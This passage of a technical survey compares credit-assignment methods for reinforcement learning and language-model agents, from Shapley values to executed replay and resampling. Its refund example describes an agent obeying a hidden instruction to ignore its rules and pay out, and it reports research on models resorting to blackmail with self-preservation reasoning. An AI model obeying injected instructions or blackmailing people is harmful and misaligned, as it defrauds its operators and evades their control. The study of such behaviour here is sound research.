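Nobody has to observe the coin to remove its effect. Mesnard, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantile Credit Assignment*, infer the level of luck from the return itself. They train a network to predict the quantiles of the return for each state and action, written Q(s, a, τ). When τ is 0.9, for instance, this is the return that the agent falls short of 90 per cent of the time after taking action a in state s. The credit calculation has three steps:

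1. Find the level τ at which Q(s, a, τ) equals the observed return.
2. Average the returns of all actions at that level, weighted by the policy: b = Σ π(a′ | s) Q(s, a′, τ).
3. Subtract b from the observed return.

In the coin example, a return of 101 is in the upper half of the returns for acting. The upper half of the returns for not acting is 100, so the baseline is 100.5 and the signal is +0.5, the same as if the result of the coin flip were known. The variance of the signal falls from 2,500.25 to 0.25.

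The level τ serves as Φ. With exact quantiles, τ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the action, so it is independent of the action and the gradient is unbiased. If the network's quantiles are wrong, the inferred level can depend on the action, which biases the gradient. An ordinary state baseline avoids this risk because it adds no bias, however inaccurate it is.

Reading the result as a counterfactual requires the stronger assumption that if an episode was lucky after one action, it would have been equally lucky after any other. In the running example, this means choosing Model A over Model B, although the average gradient is the same under both.

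A variant of the method uses later observations to help determine the level of luck. For example, a driver who meets heavy rain after choosing a route home can infer that any route would have been slow. Mesnard, Chen and colleagues report that both versions greatly outperformed earlier methods on difficult credit problems. The quantiles describe how much returns vary through luck, but not how far the network's estimates may be from the true quantiles.

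### Dividing a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, account for luck separately at every step. They treat the environment's randomness as the choices of a second agent, called nature, which picks the next state after each action. Nature's advantage at step t is

B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ]

This is how much better the actual next state is than the average next state after the same action. Adding the agent's advantage gives A + B = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the immediate reward. When we add these up over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving

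G = V(s₀) + Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The return is therefore the average return from the starting state, plus the agent's skill, plus luck. When the agent succeeds on the luck branch described earlier, ½ of the return comes from the starting state's average and ½ from luck, while on the skill branch the second ½ comes from the last action.

Skill here means doing better than the agent's own policy does on average. An agent that always makes the best move has an advantage of zero at every step, and its ability appears only in V(s₀). The formula is therefore better for training an agent than for judging how good it is.

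Pan and Schölkopf estimate the three parts by fitting them jointly so that they add up to the recorded returns. To distinguish the parts, the method requires the agent's advantages to average zero under the policy and nature's to average zero over the possible next states. The records may come from any policy, even one whose action probabilities are unknown, but the solution is unique only if the records cover every possible transition. The state must also include every confounder.

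The second constraint requires a model of how the environment moves from state to state. Pan and Schölkopf train a network that compresses these transitions into a small set of codes, which adds computation and settings to tune. They compared three versions on the five simplified video games of the MinAtar suite: the full method, one without the luck term, and one with neither correction. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, and the results cover 20 random seeds.

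In the games without randomness, removing the luck term made no difference, but removing the skill term as well made performance much worse. In the games with randomness, the full method did best, the version without the luck term came second, and the uncorrected version came last.

How closely the formula fits the recorded episodes is a partial check on the estimates. With the true A, B and V, it fits every episode exactly, even in a random environment, so any gap means the estimates are wrong. A small gap is weaker evidence that they are right, because a flexible network can fit a limited set of records while dividing skill and luck wrongly.

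### Hindsight credit for language-model agents

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts hindsight ratios to agents that act by writing text. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the language model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took, without training a classifier. The score is a geometric mean over the action's tokens, which keeps long actions from being penalized for their length.

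The ratio should divide this score by the probability of the action when the outcome is unknown. Tan and colleagues consider that probability intractable because there are too many possible texts, so they divide by the average score of the episode's actions instead. They limit the result to a fixed range and multiply it by the discounted final reward. They then normalise this product across the group of episodes and add it to the usual GRPO advantage. They set negative hindsight signals in successful episodes to zero so that the method does not penalise steps on the way to a success.

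HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by the average across the episode instead of by the action's original probability, so its ratio compares the action with other actions. Suppose an episode has two routine actions, which the model would take with probability 0.9 whether or not it knew the outcome, and one unusual action, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 once the model knows that the episode succeeded. The true hindsight ratios are 1, 1 and 3. The average hindsight probability is 0.7, so HCAPO's ratios are about 1.29, 1.29 and 0.43, and the decisive action gets the lowest ratio instead of the highest.

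HCAPO also can't find the mistake in a failed episode. If failure earns 0, multiplying by the reward makes every step's hindsight value 0.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, where the agent shops on a website. GiGPO is an earlier method that uses states shared between episodes to compare steps. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds:

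| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 87.0 ± 4.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 2.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 1.0 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 ± 3.7 | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 73.8 ± 2.8 |

The gains over GRPO are large, but most of the leads over GiGPO are well within the variation between seeds. The figures for both older methods come from earlier papers, not new runs. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions raised the 7B model's ALFWorld score to 96.9 per cent.

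On seven sets of search questions, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3 per cent for HCAPO with the 7B model, against 47.2 for GiGPO. But the seven scores they list for HCAPO average 47.3, so the two methods are nearly equal there too. Scoring actions step by step clearly helps, but these results do not show that hindsight is the best way to do it.

HCAPO also shortened WebShop episodes from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the removal of redundant actions, which became rarer during training. But they define an action as redundant if its hindsight score is 0.9 or less, so the decline in redundant actions is not independent evidence that the scores are right. The discount in the hindsight term also favours short episodes by itself. The scores have no error estimates, and better training results do not show that they pick out the decisive steps. Tan and colleagues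 acknowledge that small models may give imprecise scores and that a prompt containing the outcome differs from the one the model has when it acts.

The scoring takes about 8.3 per cent of training time. *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids the extra pass through the model by applying Bayes' rule in the other direction. If the outcome is success, the hindsight ratio is the probability of success from the next state divided by the probability from the current state, so the program needs only one number per state. The denominator is still correct, but the next state reflects chance as well as the action. If a lucky event raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 1, the ratio is 2 even for an action that did not influence the event.

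## Dividing credit among actions that work only together

Hindsight ratios and improved baselines estimate the effect of one action at a time. When two actions produce a result only in combination, their separate effects need not add up to the result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) demonstrates this on a simulated failure whose cause is known. To find the step that made a language-model agent fail, the program of the same name redraws steps from the agent's own policy and runs the episode forward again.

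The simulated agent takes three steps, and the outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. In the recorded episode, both did. Shah gives their total effect as 1 − q² = 0.91, so each must go wrong with probability q = 0.3 when redrawn.

| Steps redrawn | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| first only | 0.3 |
| second only | 0.3 |
| both | 0.09 |

The program's single-step method redraws a step and everything after it. Redrawing from the first step lowers the chance of failure by 0.91, and redrawing from the second lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, although the two steps together account for only 0.91. Redrawing each step alone also gives too large a total, 1.40, because each effect is 0.70. The total is too small if we measure each step's effect while redrawing the other step in every run. Fixing one step at its bad value then raises the chance of failure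 only from 0.09 to 0.30, so each effect is 0.21 and the total is 0.42.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. Let v(S) be the chance of failure when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the rest. We start with no steps kept, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each step with the change it makes. A step's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

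φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of steps that do not contain step i, T is the number of steps, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before i.

In Shah's example, keeping the first step raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, and then keeping the second raises it to 1. The first step therefore gets a credit of 0.21 and the second gets 0.70. Adding the second step before the first swaps these credits, so each step averages 0.455 over the two orders. The third step gets 0 because it never changes the chance of failure.

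Shapley's division is the only one with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total effect.
- Symmetry: two steps that always make the same difference get the same credit.
- Null player: a step that never makes a difference gets no credit.
- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two scores, a step's credit is the sum of its credits for each score.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025), which applies Shapley values to teams of language models, and Li and colleagues both describe the division as unique but list only the first three properties. Those three don't make it unique, because an equal split among all the steps that ever make a difference would also satisfy them.

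Shapley values also give credit to redundant causes. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses grass that is wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Removing either cause alone leaves the grass wet. Suppose that each occurs independently on 30 per cent of days, so the grass is wet on 51 per cent. On a day with both, the total effect is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, and each cause gets half of it, 0.245.

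Both approaches are used to train language models. Zhang lists C3 and CCPO, which leave out one agent turn at a time, and SCAR, which uses Shapley values. Shapley values suit a training method that has to divide a fixed reward, because they add up to the total. But a developer who wants to prevent Shah's failure needs to know that redrawing either step alone would lower the chance of failure by 0.70. No change to a single step would lower it by 0.455.

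### Sampling the orders

The number of sets doubles with each extra step, so 20 steps give more than a million. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by using the structure of a known causal model, but an evaluator with only an agent's log has no such model. Shah instead samples random orders, pairs each order with its reverse, and estimates each v(S) from repeated runs.

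For the two-step failure, this gave credits of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact 0.455. All three credits added up to 0.909, against an exact total of 0.91. The close totals are only weak evidence that the credit was divided correctly. Within any one order, each intermediate estimate of v(S) raises one step's credit and lowers the next step's by the same amount, so any error in it cancels from the sum.

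Shah warns against saving an estimate of v(S) and reusing it whenever the same set comes up again. The method calculates confidence intervals from the variation in a step's credit between samples. Suppose that only the two relevant steps exist and that each v(S) comes from 20 runs. Averaging an order with its reverse gives the first step a credit of

½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

With saved values, every pair of orders gives the same number, so the confidence interval has zero width. But that number still has a standard error of about 0.08, because the saved values come from only 20 runs per set. Fresh runs make this error visible and reduce it to about 0.011 after 50 pairs.

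### Replaying an episode with some actions replaced

Lee and colleagues combined Shapley values with counterfactuals to explain single events, and Li and colleagues apply the combination to reinforcement learning. Their counterfactual Shapley credit has to meet four requirements:

- Causal admissibility: an action that did not cause the outcome gets no credit.
- Causal power: an action that did cause it gets some credit.
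- Causal normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one whose alternatives were more probable gets more credit.
- Causal effect scaling: against the same alternatives, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

The calculation starts from a recorded episode with return Y. For any set Z of its actions, a simulator replays the episode with those actions replaced, which gives a new return Y(Z). The joint effect of the set is Y − Y(Z), and the Shapley formula divides the effect of replacing every action. The replay begins in the recorded starting state and follows these rules at each step:

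1. If the action is in Z, draw a new one from a baseline policy.
2. If it is not in Z and the replay is in the recorded state, keep the recorded action.
3. If it is not in Z but the replay is in a different state, draw an action from the agent's policy.
4. If the state and action both match the record, reuse the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, draw new ones.

The baseline may be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy, or the agent's own policy, which Li and colleagues use in training. They illustrate the choice with DoorKey, a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Against a random baseline, all 13 actions of an optimal episode get similar credit because the agent needs to get each one right, though the credit tapers off after the door. Against a baseline that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the actions after the door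 get almost no credit, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. Under both baselines, picking up the key gets about as much credit as opening the door, although it earns no immediate reward.

Li and colleagues claim to prove that their credit meets all four requirements. Lee and colleagues had proved a weaker version of causal power that allows rare exceptions, which do occur because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose an agent always saves a file in a new format and opens it with a new program, while the baseline always uses the old format and the old program. Replacing either action alone with the baseline's makes the task fail, but replacing both does not. Each action has an effect of +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so the effects cancel and the action gets no credit.

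### One coin or two

The fourth replay rule relies on Li and colleagues' assumption that different combinations of state and action have independent noise. We can test how this assumption affects credit in the skill and luck example, where the agent chooses every action at random with equal probabilities. We use the agent's own policy as the baseline. The first four rows of the table give the average return after redrawing some of the actions in a winning episode, and the last two give the resulting credits.

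| | Win on skill branch | Win on luck branch, separate coins | Win on luck branch, one coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action redrawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First action redrawn | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last action redrawn | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both redrawn | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Credit of first action | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Credit of last action | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0 |

If the noise is independent, each choice of last action has its own coin flip. Changing the action then means using a different flip, which may lose, so the last action gets as much credit as the first. Li and colleagues hold that the last action has no causal effect and should get no credit, but for a single win this is true only if both choices use the same coin flip.

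The first action also gets less credit for a win on the skill branch than for one on the luck branch, whichever coins we assume. Li and colleagues want the opposite ranking. Their ranking holds if we average over the coin, because the first action's credits for wins and losses on the luck branch then cancel to zero.

The last action's credit for a win on the luck branch is 0.375 × (1 − c), where c is the chance that the other last action would also have won. The value of c is 1 with one coin and ½ with separate coins. If the two choices always had opposite results, c would be 0 and the credit would equal that of a skilful last action. All three models produce the same records.

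The choice of model matters to an evaluator who wants to explain one episode, but not for training, because the average credit over many episodes is the same under all three. Li and colleagues assume independent noise, but their own example uses the same coin flip for both actions. The flip sets the return to 0 or 100, and acting adds 1, so acting always gets a credit of 1 against a baseline that never acts. With independent noise, it would get 51 after heads and −49 after tails.

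An evaluator who does not want to choose a model can calculate the range of answers that all compatible models allow. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for such ranges. In one of its examples, the agent moved from state 0 to state 1. The question is where it would have gone from a different starting state, which normally leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of each could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model, Oberst and Sontag's proposed way of generating noise, gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2.

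Lally and colleagues find it unreasonable that state 2 becomes more likely, since the agent could have reached it in the recorded episode but did not. They add a condition, counterfactual monotonicity, which rules this out and also prevents the observed outcome from becoming less likely. Together with counterfactual stability, this condition narrows the answer to exactly 0.4 and 0.6, the same values that independent noise would give.

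But the two approaches disagree about the luck branch. If we treat winning and losing as two final states, monotonicity requires c to be at least ½, while stability requires it to be 1, which gives the last action no credit, as with one coin. Stability therefore fits Li and colleagues' preferred verdict better than their own assumption does.

These ranges assume that the ordinary transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends them to cases where those probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

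### Training on the credits

To train an agent, Li and colleagues replace the environment's rewards with the credits, so an early action gets its share without waiting for the final reward. They argue that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The credits in an episode add up to its return minus the return with every action redrawn. The redrawn return does not depend on the recorded actions, so subtracting it, like subtracting an ordinary baseline, does not change the average update.

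If the baseline is the agent's own policy, the total credit averages zero for every policy. Maximising the total therefore leads to the optimal policy only if the baseline stays fixed while the policy changes.

The argument also covers only the total credit, not each action's own credit. With the agent's own policy as the baseline, an action's average credit is its advantage multiplied by the chance that the replay still reaches the same state after redrawing the actions that precede it in a random Shapley order. For the last action on the skill branch, that chance is 0.75 and the advantage is 0.5, which gives the 0.375 in the table. The credit has the right sign but can be much smaller than the advantage. For example, when the state is a transcript of everything the agent has written, a redrawn action almost never leads back to the recorded state, so the hundredth action's average credit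 is only about a hundredth of its advantage.

Calculating the credits exactly would require a replay for every set of actions. Li and colleagues instead sample the sets, choosing very small and very large ones most often, and use each replay to update every action's credit. They prove that the estimated credits converge to the true ones. To save time, a program can replace the end of a replay with a learned value estimate, but this adds a bias limited by the estimate's largest error.

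Some of their experiments use only one replay per episode, which makes individual credits very noisy. Suppose that, after a win on the skill branch, the only replay redraws the first action, switches to the luck branch and loses. In the two-step version, their formula then gives the first action +1.5 and the last action −1.5, although the true credits are 0.125 and 0.375. These errors cancel over many episodes, but such an estimate is too noisy to explain a single episode.

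### Results on small tasks

Li and colleagues tested their training method, φ-PPO, against ordinary policy gradients and earlier credit methods, including hindsight credit assignment and COCOA. They counted a run as successful if the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 wherever the choice mattered for 200 episodes in a row.

One test used a 100-step version of the skill and luck task, with 50 runs per condition. Several older methods did as well as φ-PPO or better when no noise was added to the rewards, but φ-PPO outperformed all of them when the noise had a standard deviation of 3. In this test, the luck branch gives its reward at the second step, so the last action cannot affect the reward under any assumption about coins. This avoids the ambiguity in the table, at least for that action.

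In a related task, only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. φ-PPO succeeded in all 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58 per cent, and PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in about 5 per cent. φ-PPO needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but the replay doubled the number of simulated steps in each episode.

The Combinatorial Lock tests delayed rewards instead. The agent must choose correctly up to 25 times in a row to earn a reward of 1, but at every step it can end the episode early for about half as much. Every method started with one successful episode in memory. Only φ-PPO still worked on chains longer than 10 steps. But it failed too without a second component, which replays past episodes more often if they contain actions with large credits. PPO with prioritised replay also failed.

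φ-PPO used 16 replays per episode on the lock, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it did not win on the total number of simulated steps. Its performance also declined on the longest chains. Redrawing a few actions at random nearly always breaks a long chain, so most replays earn nothing and reveal little about which action mattered.

These results show that the credits can speed up learning when rewards are noisy or delayed. They are weaker evidence that the credits are right in single episodes, because an agent can still learn when errors average out. All the tasks have few enough states to list (DoorKey has 400), and Li and colleagues leave video games and simulated robots to future work. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a recorded state, which is much harder to provide for an agent that sends emails or changes files.

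## Changing the action and running the episode again

Counterfactual Shapley credit replays an episode with many different sets of actions replaced. A simpler experiment changes one action and measures how often the agent then succeeds. It is called executed replay, and it has five steps:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the moment before the action.
2. Keep the earlier actions, and redraw or replace this one.
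3. Let the agent continue under its usual policy to the end of the episode, many times.
4. Do the same with the recorded action left in place.
5. Subtract one success rate from the other.

If the starting state is fully restored for every run, no hidden difference between starting conditions can favour either set of runs. Replay then removes the confounding that affects ordinary records. The result is still an average over the random events that follow, so its precision depends on the number of runs.

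### Three ways to change an action

Suppose an agent tried to install a program and failed. At one step it edited a settings file by hand. It does this 90 per cent of the time in that situation, and 20 per cent of those runs succeed. The other 10 per cent of the time it runs a setup script, and 70 per cent of those runs succeed. An engineer who has read the solution knows a command that always works, but the agent would never try it on its own.

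| Change at that step | Success rate | Gain over the recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the agent's policy | 25% | 5 points |
| Force the setup script | 70% | 50 points |
| Substitute the engineer's command | 100% | 80 points |

Redrawing the action shows whether the recorded action was worse than what the agent usually does at this step. The gain of 5 points means the recorded action's advantage is −5 points. Forcing the script compares that action with the recorded one. Substituting the correct command shows whether any action at this step could have saved the task, but the result may reveal more about the engineer's knowledge than about the agent's mistake.

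Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, train software agents with a mixture of these. They draw the alternative from the agent's policy but reject it if it matches the recorded action. In the example, only the script is left, so the gain is 50 points instead of 5. If the policy takes the recorded action with probability π, excluding it divides the advantage by 1 − π, so habitual actions get much more credit or blame than their advantage would give them. (Li, Wang and colleagues also sharpen the policy's probabilities slightly, which can change the mix of alternatives.)

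### The latest step that could have rescued the run

At a given step, Causal Agent Replay, Shah's program for explaining failures, can sample the action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history that the agent sees, or hand the rest of the episode to a different model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that if only the history is edited, the agent may continue from a situation that could never arise, such as a log that omits a mistake alongside a file that the mistake damaged.

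To look for a cause, the program redraws from each step and compares the resulting failure rate with the recorded run. It puts a Wilson interval around the rate, which gives a sensible range even when every run ends the same way. For example, after 20 failures in 20 runs, the interval for the failure rate is 84 to 100 per cent. The program calculates a bootstrap interval for the difference from the recorded run by repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the difference.

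Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and pay a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose it gives in to such messages 40 per cent of the time:

| Redraw from | Refunds paid | Fall from the recorded run |
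|---|---|---|
| looking up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| deciding to pay | 40% | 60 points |
| issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |
| writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because the agent decides again afterwards. Shah picks the latest step whose interval excludes zero, which here is the decision. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, the last point at which deciding again could still rescue the run. In a test on a simulated three-step episode, the program correctly identified the middle step as the decisive one.

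The rule picks a single step, so it misses part of the cause when two steps together produce the outcome. In the simulated failure that needed two bad steps, it would pick the second, although redrawing only the first would have prevented the failure just as often. For such cases, the program offers a Shapley division, which splits the credit among the steps.

Subtracting neighbouring rows assigns credit to each step without more runs. In the refund example, the lookup gets 0 points and the decision gets 60. In the joint failure, subtraction divides the total effect between the two steps, but the second gets more only because it came later.

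Luck in the environment can also mislead the rule. Suppose an episode on the luck branch ended in failure, and the evaluator redraws the last action and flips the coin again. Half of the reruns succeed, so the rule picks the last action, even though it had no influence. The rule makes this mistake because it compares many reruns with a single recorded outcome. If the evaluator also reran the recorded action, those reruns would succeed half the time too, and the difference in success rate would be zero.

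The step that the rule picks as the cause can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose redrawing a late step would rescue the run 2 per cent of the time. In 20 reruns, there is a two in three chance of seeing no rescue, so the rule would usually pick an earlier step. In 1,000 reruns, the interval would almost certainly exclude zero, and the rule would pick the late step. An evaluator should therefore look at the size of each effect as well as whether its interval excludes zero.

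### Counting a step as a cause if any repair works

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses corrected actions instead of redrawn ones. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes small corrections, normally three. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

This score can only rise with more attempts. If each of K independent proposals succeeds with probability p, the step scores 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K:

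| Chance that one proposal succeeds | 1 proposal | 3 proposals | 5 proposals | 10 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

The original step may have done no harm. If the agent succeeds in 20 per cent of fresh attempts whatever happens at a given step, a trivial rewording of that step has a 20 per cent chance of appearing to repair the run. With three proposals per step, about half of the harmless steps would score 1.

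Bonagiri and colleagues report that most repaired runs have only one or two steps with a score of 1. But when they tried five proposals per step on arithmetic word problems, at least two of the five succeeded at 615 of the 825 steps. These runs averaged about eight steps, so about six steps per run would have scored 1.

The prompt for the corrections also includes the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer made little difference on the arithmetic problems and slightly helped on programming tasks. But the share of successful proposals fell from 63 to 41 per cent on a set of difficult search questions and from 65 to 59 per cent on medical questions, so the scores on those tasks partly reflect the helper's knowledge of the answer. The main result, 555 repairs among 1,299 failed runs, also relies on answers that a deployed agent would not have.

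On three of the four benchmarks, a language model predicted the outcome of each correction, so those scores do not come from running the episodes again. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 60 repairs on the search and medical questions by hand, and 45 of the 51 they could judge were right. Their precision measure is less informative because it counts a flagged step as correct if some correction reverses the outcome, which is the same test used to flag the step.

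The share of proposed corrections that succeed would be a better score, because extra attempts make it more precise without inflating it. It would be most informative when compared with the success rate of reruns without any correction.

### Resampling a line of reasoning

A model's written reasoning is easier to restore than a website or a robot, because the state is just the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) used this to train models on mathematics. At each reasoning step, it sampled several completions of the text so far and took their average reward as the value of that state. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, the same subtraction of neighbouring rows as in the refund example.

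They found that most steps barely change the chance of success. Training on these advantages reached the peak accuracy of PPO and other methods in as little as a third of the time. PPO's value network, which predicts these values without reruns, was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes training that restarts failed solutions either from a random step or from the step the model identifies as its first mistake. Restarting at a suspected mistake concentrates the runs where they are likely to be useful, if the model can find its own mistakes.

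In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use resampling to explain a solution. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. For every sentence, they compared 100 completions that kept it with 100 that replaced it with a newly sampled sentence. The model often writes a new sentence with the same meaning, which reveals little about whether the original mattered, so they counted only replacements with a different meaning. They defined a sentence's importance as how much the distribution of final answers differs between the two sets, measured by KL divergence.

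Sentences that make a plan or go back on an earlier idea had more influence than those that recall facts or calculate. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, makes calculations seem most important. But a calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan, in which case the model will produce it again after any redraw.

KL divergence measures how much the answers changed but not whether they improved. It cannot be negative, so sampling noise produces a positive score even for a sentence that has no effect. With two possible answers and 100 runs in each condition, the score for such a sentence averages about 0.01. The main results come from only 20 solutions by one model.

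The later paper *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied fictional scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail, and tested the effect of inserting sentences meant to discourage it. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs mostly had effects near zero. Sentences the model itself produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. The model tends to ignore or soon override text that does not fit its train of thought. Forcing an action the policy would never take can therefore understate the effect of that kind of action.

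Macar and colleagues also found that a removed idea often comes back a few sentences later. They therefore kept resampling until they had runs where it never returned, and measured its effect only in those. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them changed almost nothing. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects.

The result for self-preservation is the more convincing of the two, because choosing runs by what happens later can exaggerate an effect. If the model never returns to a plan for blackmail during a run, then almost by definition the run contains no blackmail, whatever the reason the model didn't return to the plan.

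### How many runs it takes

The precision of a replay follows from the usual formula for comparing two success rates. If the rates are p and q and each comes from n runs, the 95 per cent interval for their difference extends

1.96 × √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n)

on either side of the estimate. When both rates are near one half, this is 1.96 × √(0.5/n). An interval of plus or minus 10 points therefore needs 1.96² × 0.5/0.1², or about 192 runs for each version of the action.

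| Runs of each version | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 16 | ± 35 points |
| 100 | ± 14 points |
| 192 | ± 10 points |
| 768 | ± 5 points |

With 16 runs of each version, an action that raises the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent would usually be indistinguishable from one that does nothing. The same precision takes fewer runs when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If both rates are near 95 per cent, about 37 runs of each version are enough to estimate the difference to within plus or minus 10 points.

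To test a whole episode, neighbouring steps can share runs, as in VinePPO. An episode of 50 steps then needs 50 × 192 = 9,600 runs. Many of these start late in the episode, so together they take about as much work as 4,900 complete episodes. Even then, with a separate 95 per cent interval for each of the 50 steps, two or three steps that had no effect would seem to matter by chance.

Training can use far fewer runs because errors average out over many episodes. Li, Wang and colleagues choose at most four steps per episode and run one alternative for each, so every estimate is −1, 0 or 1. This still raised the computing time of a full training run from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. With equal running time, their agent solved 41.7 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues, compared with 36.7 per cent for ordinary GRPO.

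When runs are scarce, an evaluator can avoid overconfidence by using a deliberately low estimate of the success rate. *RESCUE* (2026) does this in a method for testing alarms on robots, which restores a saved state several times and estimates the chance of success after each possible response. Four successes in four runs count as about 0.86 rather than 1.

### Giving both versions the same luck

Reusing the same random numbers can also reduce the number of runs needed. In ordinary replay, each run draws new random numbers after the action, which adds noise to the difference in reward between the two actions. Simulation researchers have long reduced this noise by using common random numbers, so that the same chance events occur in both runs.

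Suppose an action raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and each pair of runs has one with the action and one without. If luck is independent between the runs, only the run with the action succeeds in 30 per cent of pairs, and only the run without it succeeds in 20 per cent, so the outcomes differ in half the pairs. If sharing luck between the runs eliminates the pairs where only the run without the action succeeds, the outcomes differ in just 10 per cent of pairs, always in the action's favour. An interval of plus or minus 10 points then needs about 35 pairs instead of 188.

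In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) do this for language models that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. A language model can choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Their method, TWICE, labels these numbers by turn, line and position, so later turns still use the same numbers even if a changed search query is longer than the original.

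They prove that sharing numbers keeps the average estimate correct, however well the two runs stay aligned. Sharing also multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In their experiments, the share of credits with the wrong sign fell from 21.7 to 6.9 per cent. On seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TWICE averaged 42.7 per cent, compared with 40.3 for Counterfactual Rollout Replay using the same amount of generated text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 46.5 and 44.3.

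When a computer generates all the noise, an experimenter can also use common random numbers to run the same episode twice with the same noise. This experiment would have separated Models A and B in the discussion of necessity. But the programmer still decides which random number goes with which choice, and that decision can change the verdict on a single episode, though not the average effect. For example, numbering the tokens from the start of the episode would pair the runs differently from TWICE's labels.

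### Whether the replay starts from the same state

A saved state can omit something important even when it looks complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random. They restored each state in a new process with the same random seed as the live run, and used a fixed script in place of a language model. The restored copies matched the saved state exactly, and five copies of each state always agreed with one another. But the copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

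The snapshots did not include the position in the stream of random numbers, so the copies started again from the beginning, while the live run had already used some of the numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run. Comparing copies with each other had hidden the problem. Looking only at final grades would also have hidden it, because the script kept retrying until its tools worked, so the grades never changed.

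An evaluator who only wants an average effect needs new random draws in each rerun and does not have to reproduce the live run's draws. Copies that all start at the same point in the random stream get the same sequence of tool failures, so averaging 192 of them would still leave the result dependent on a single random sequence.

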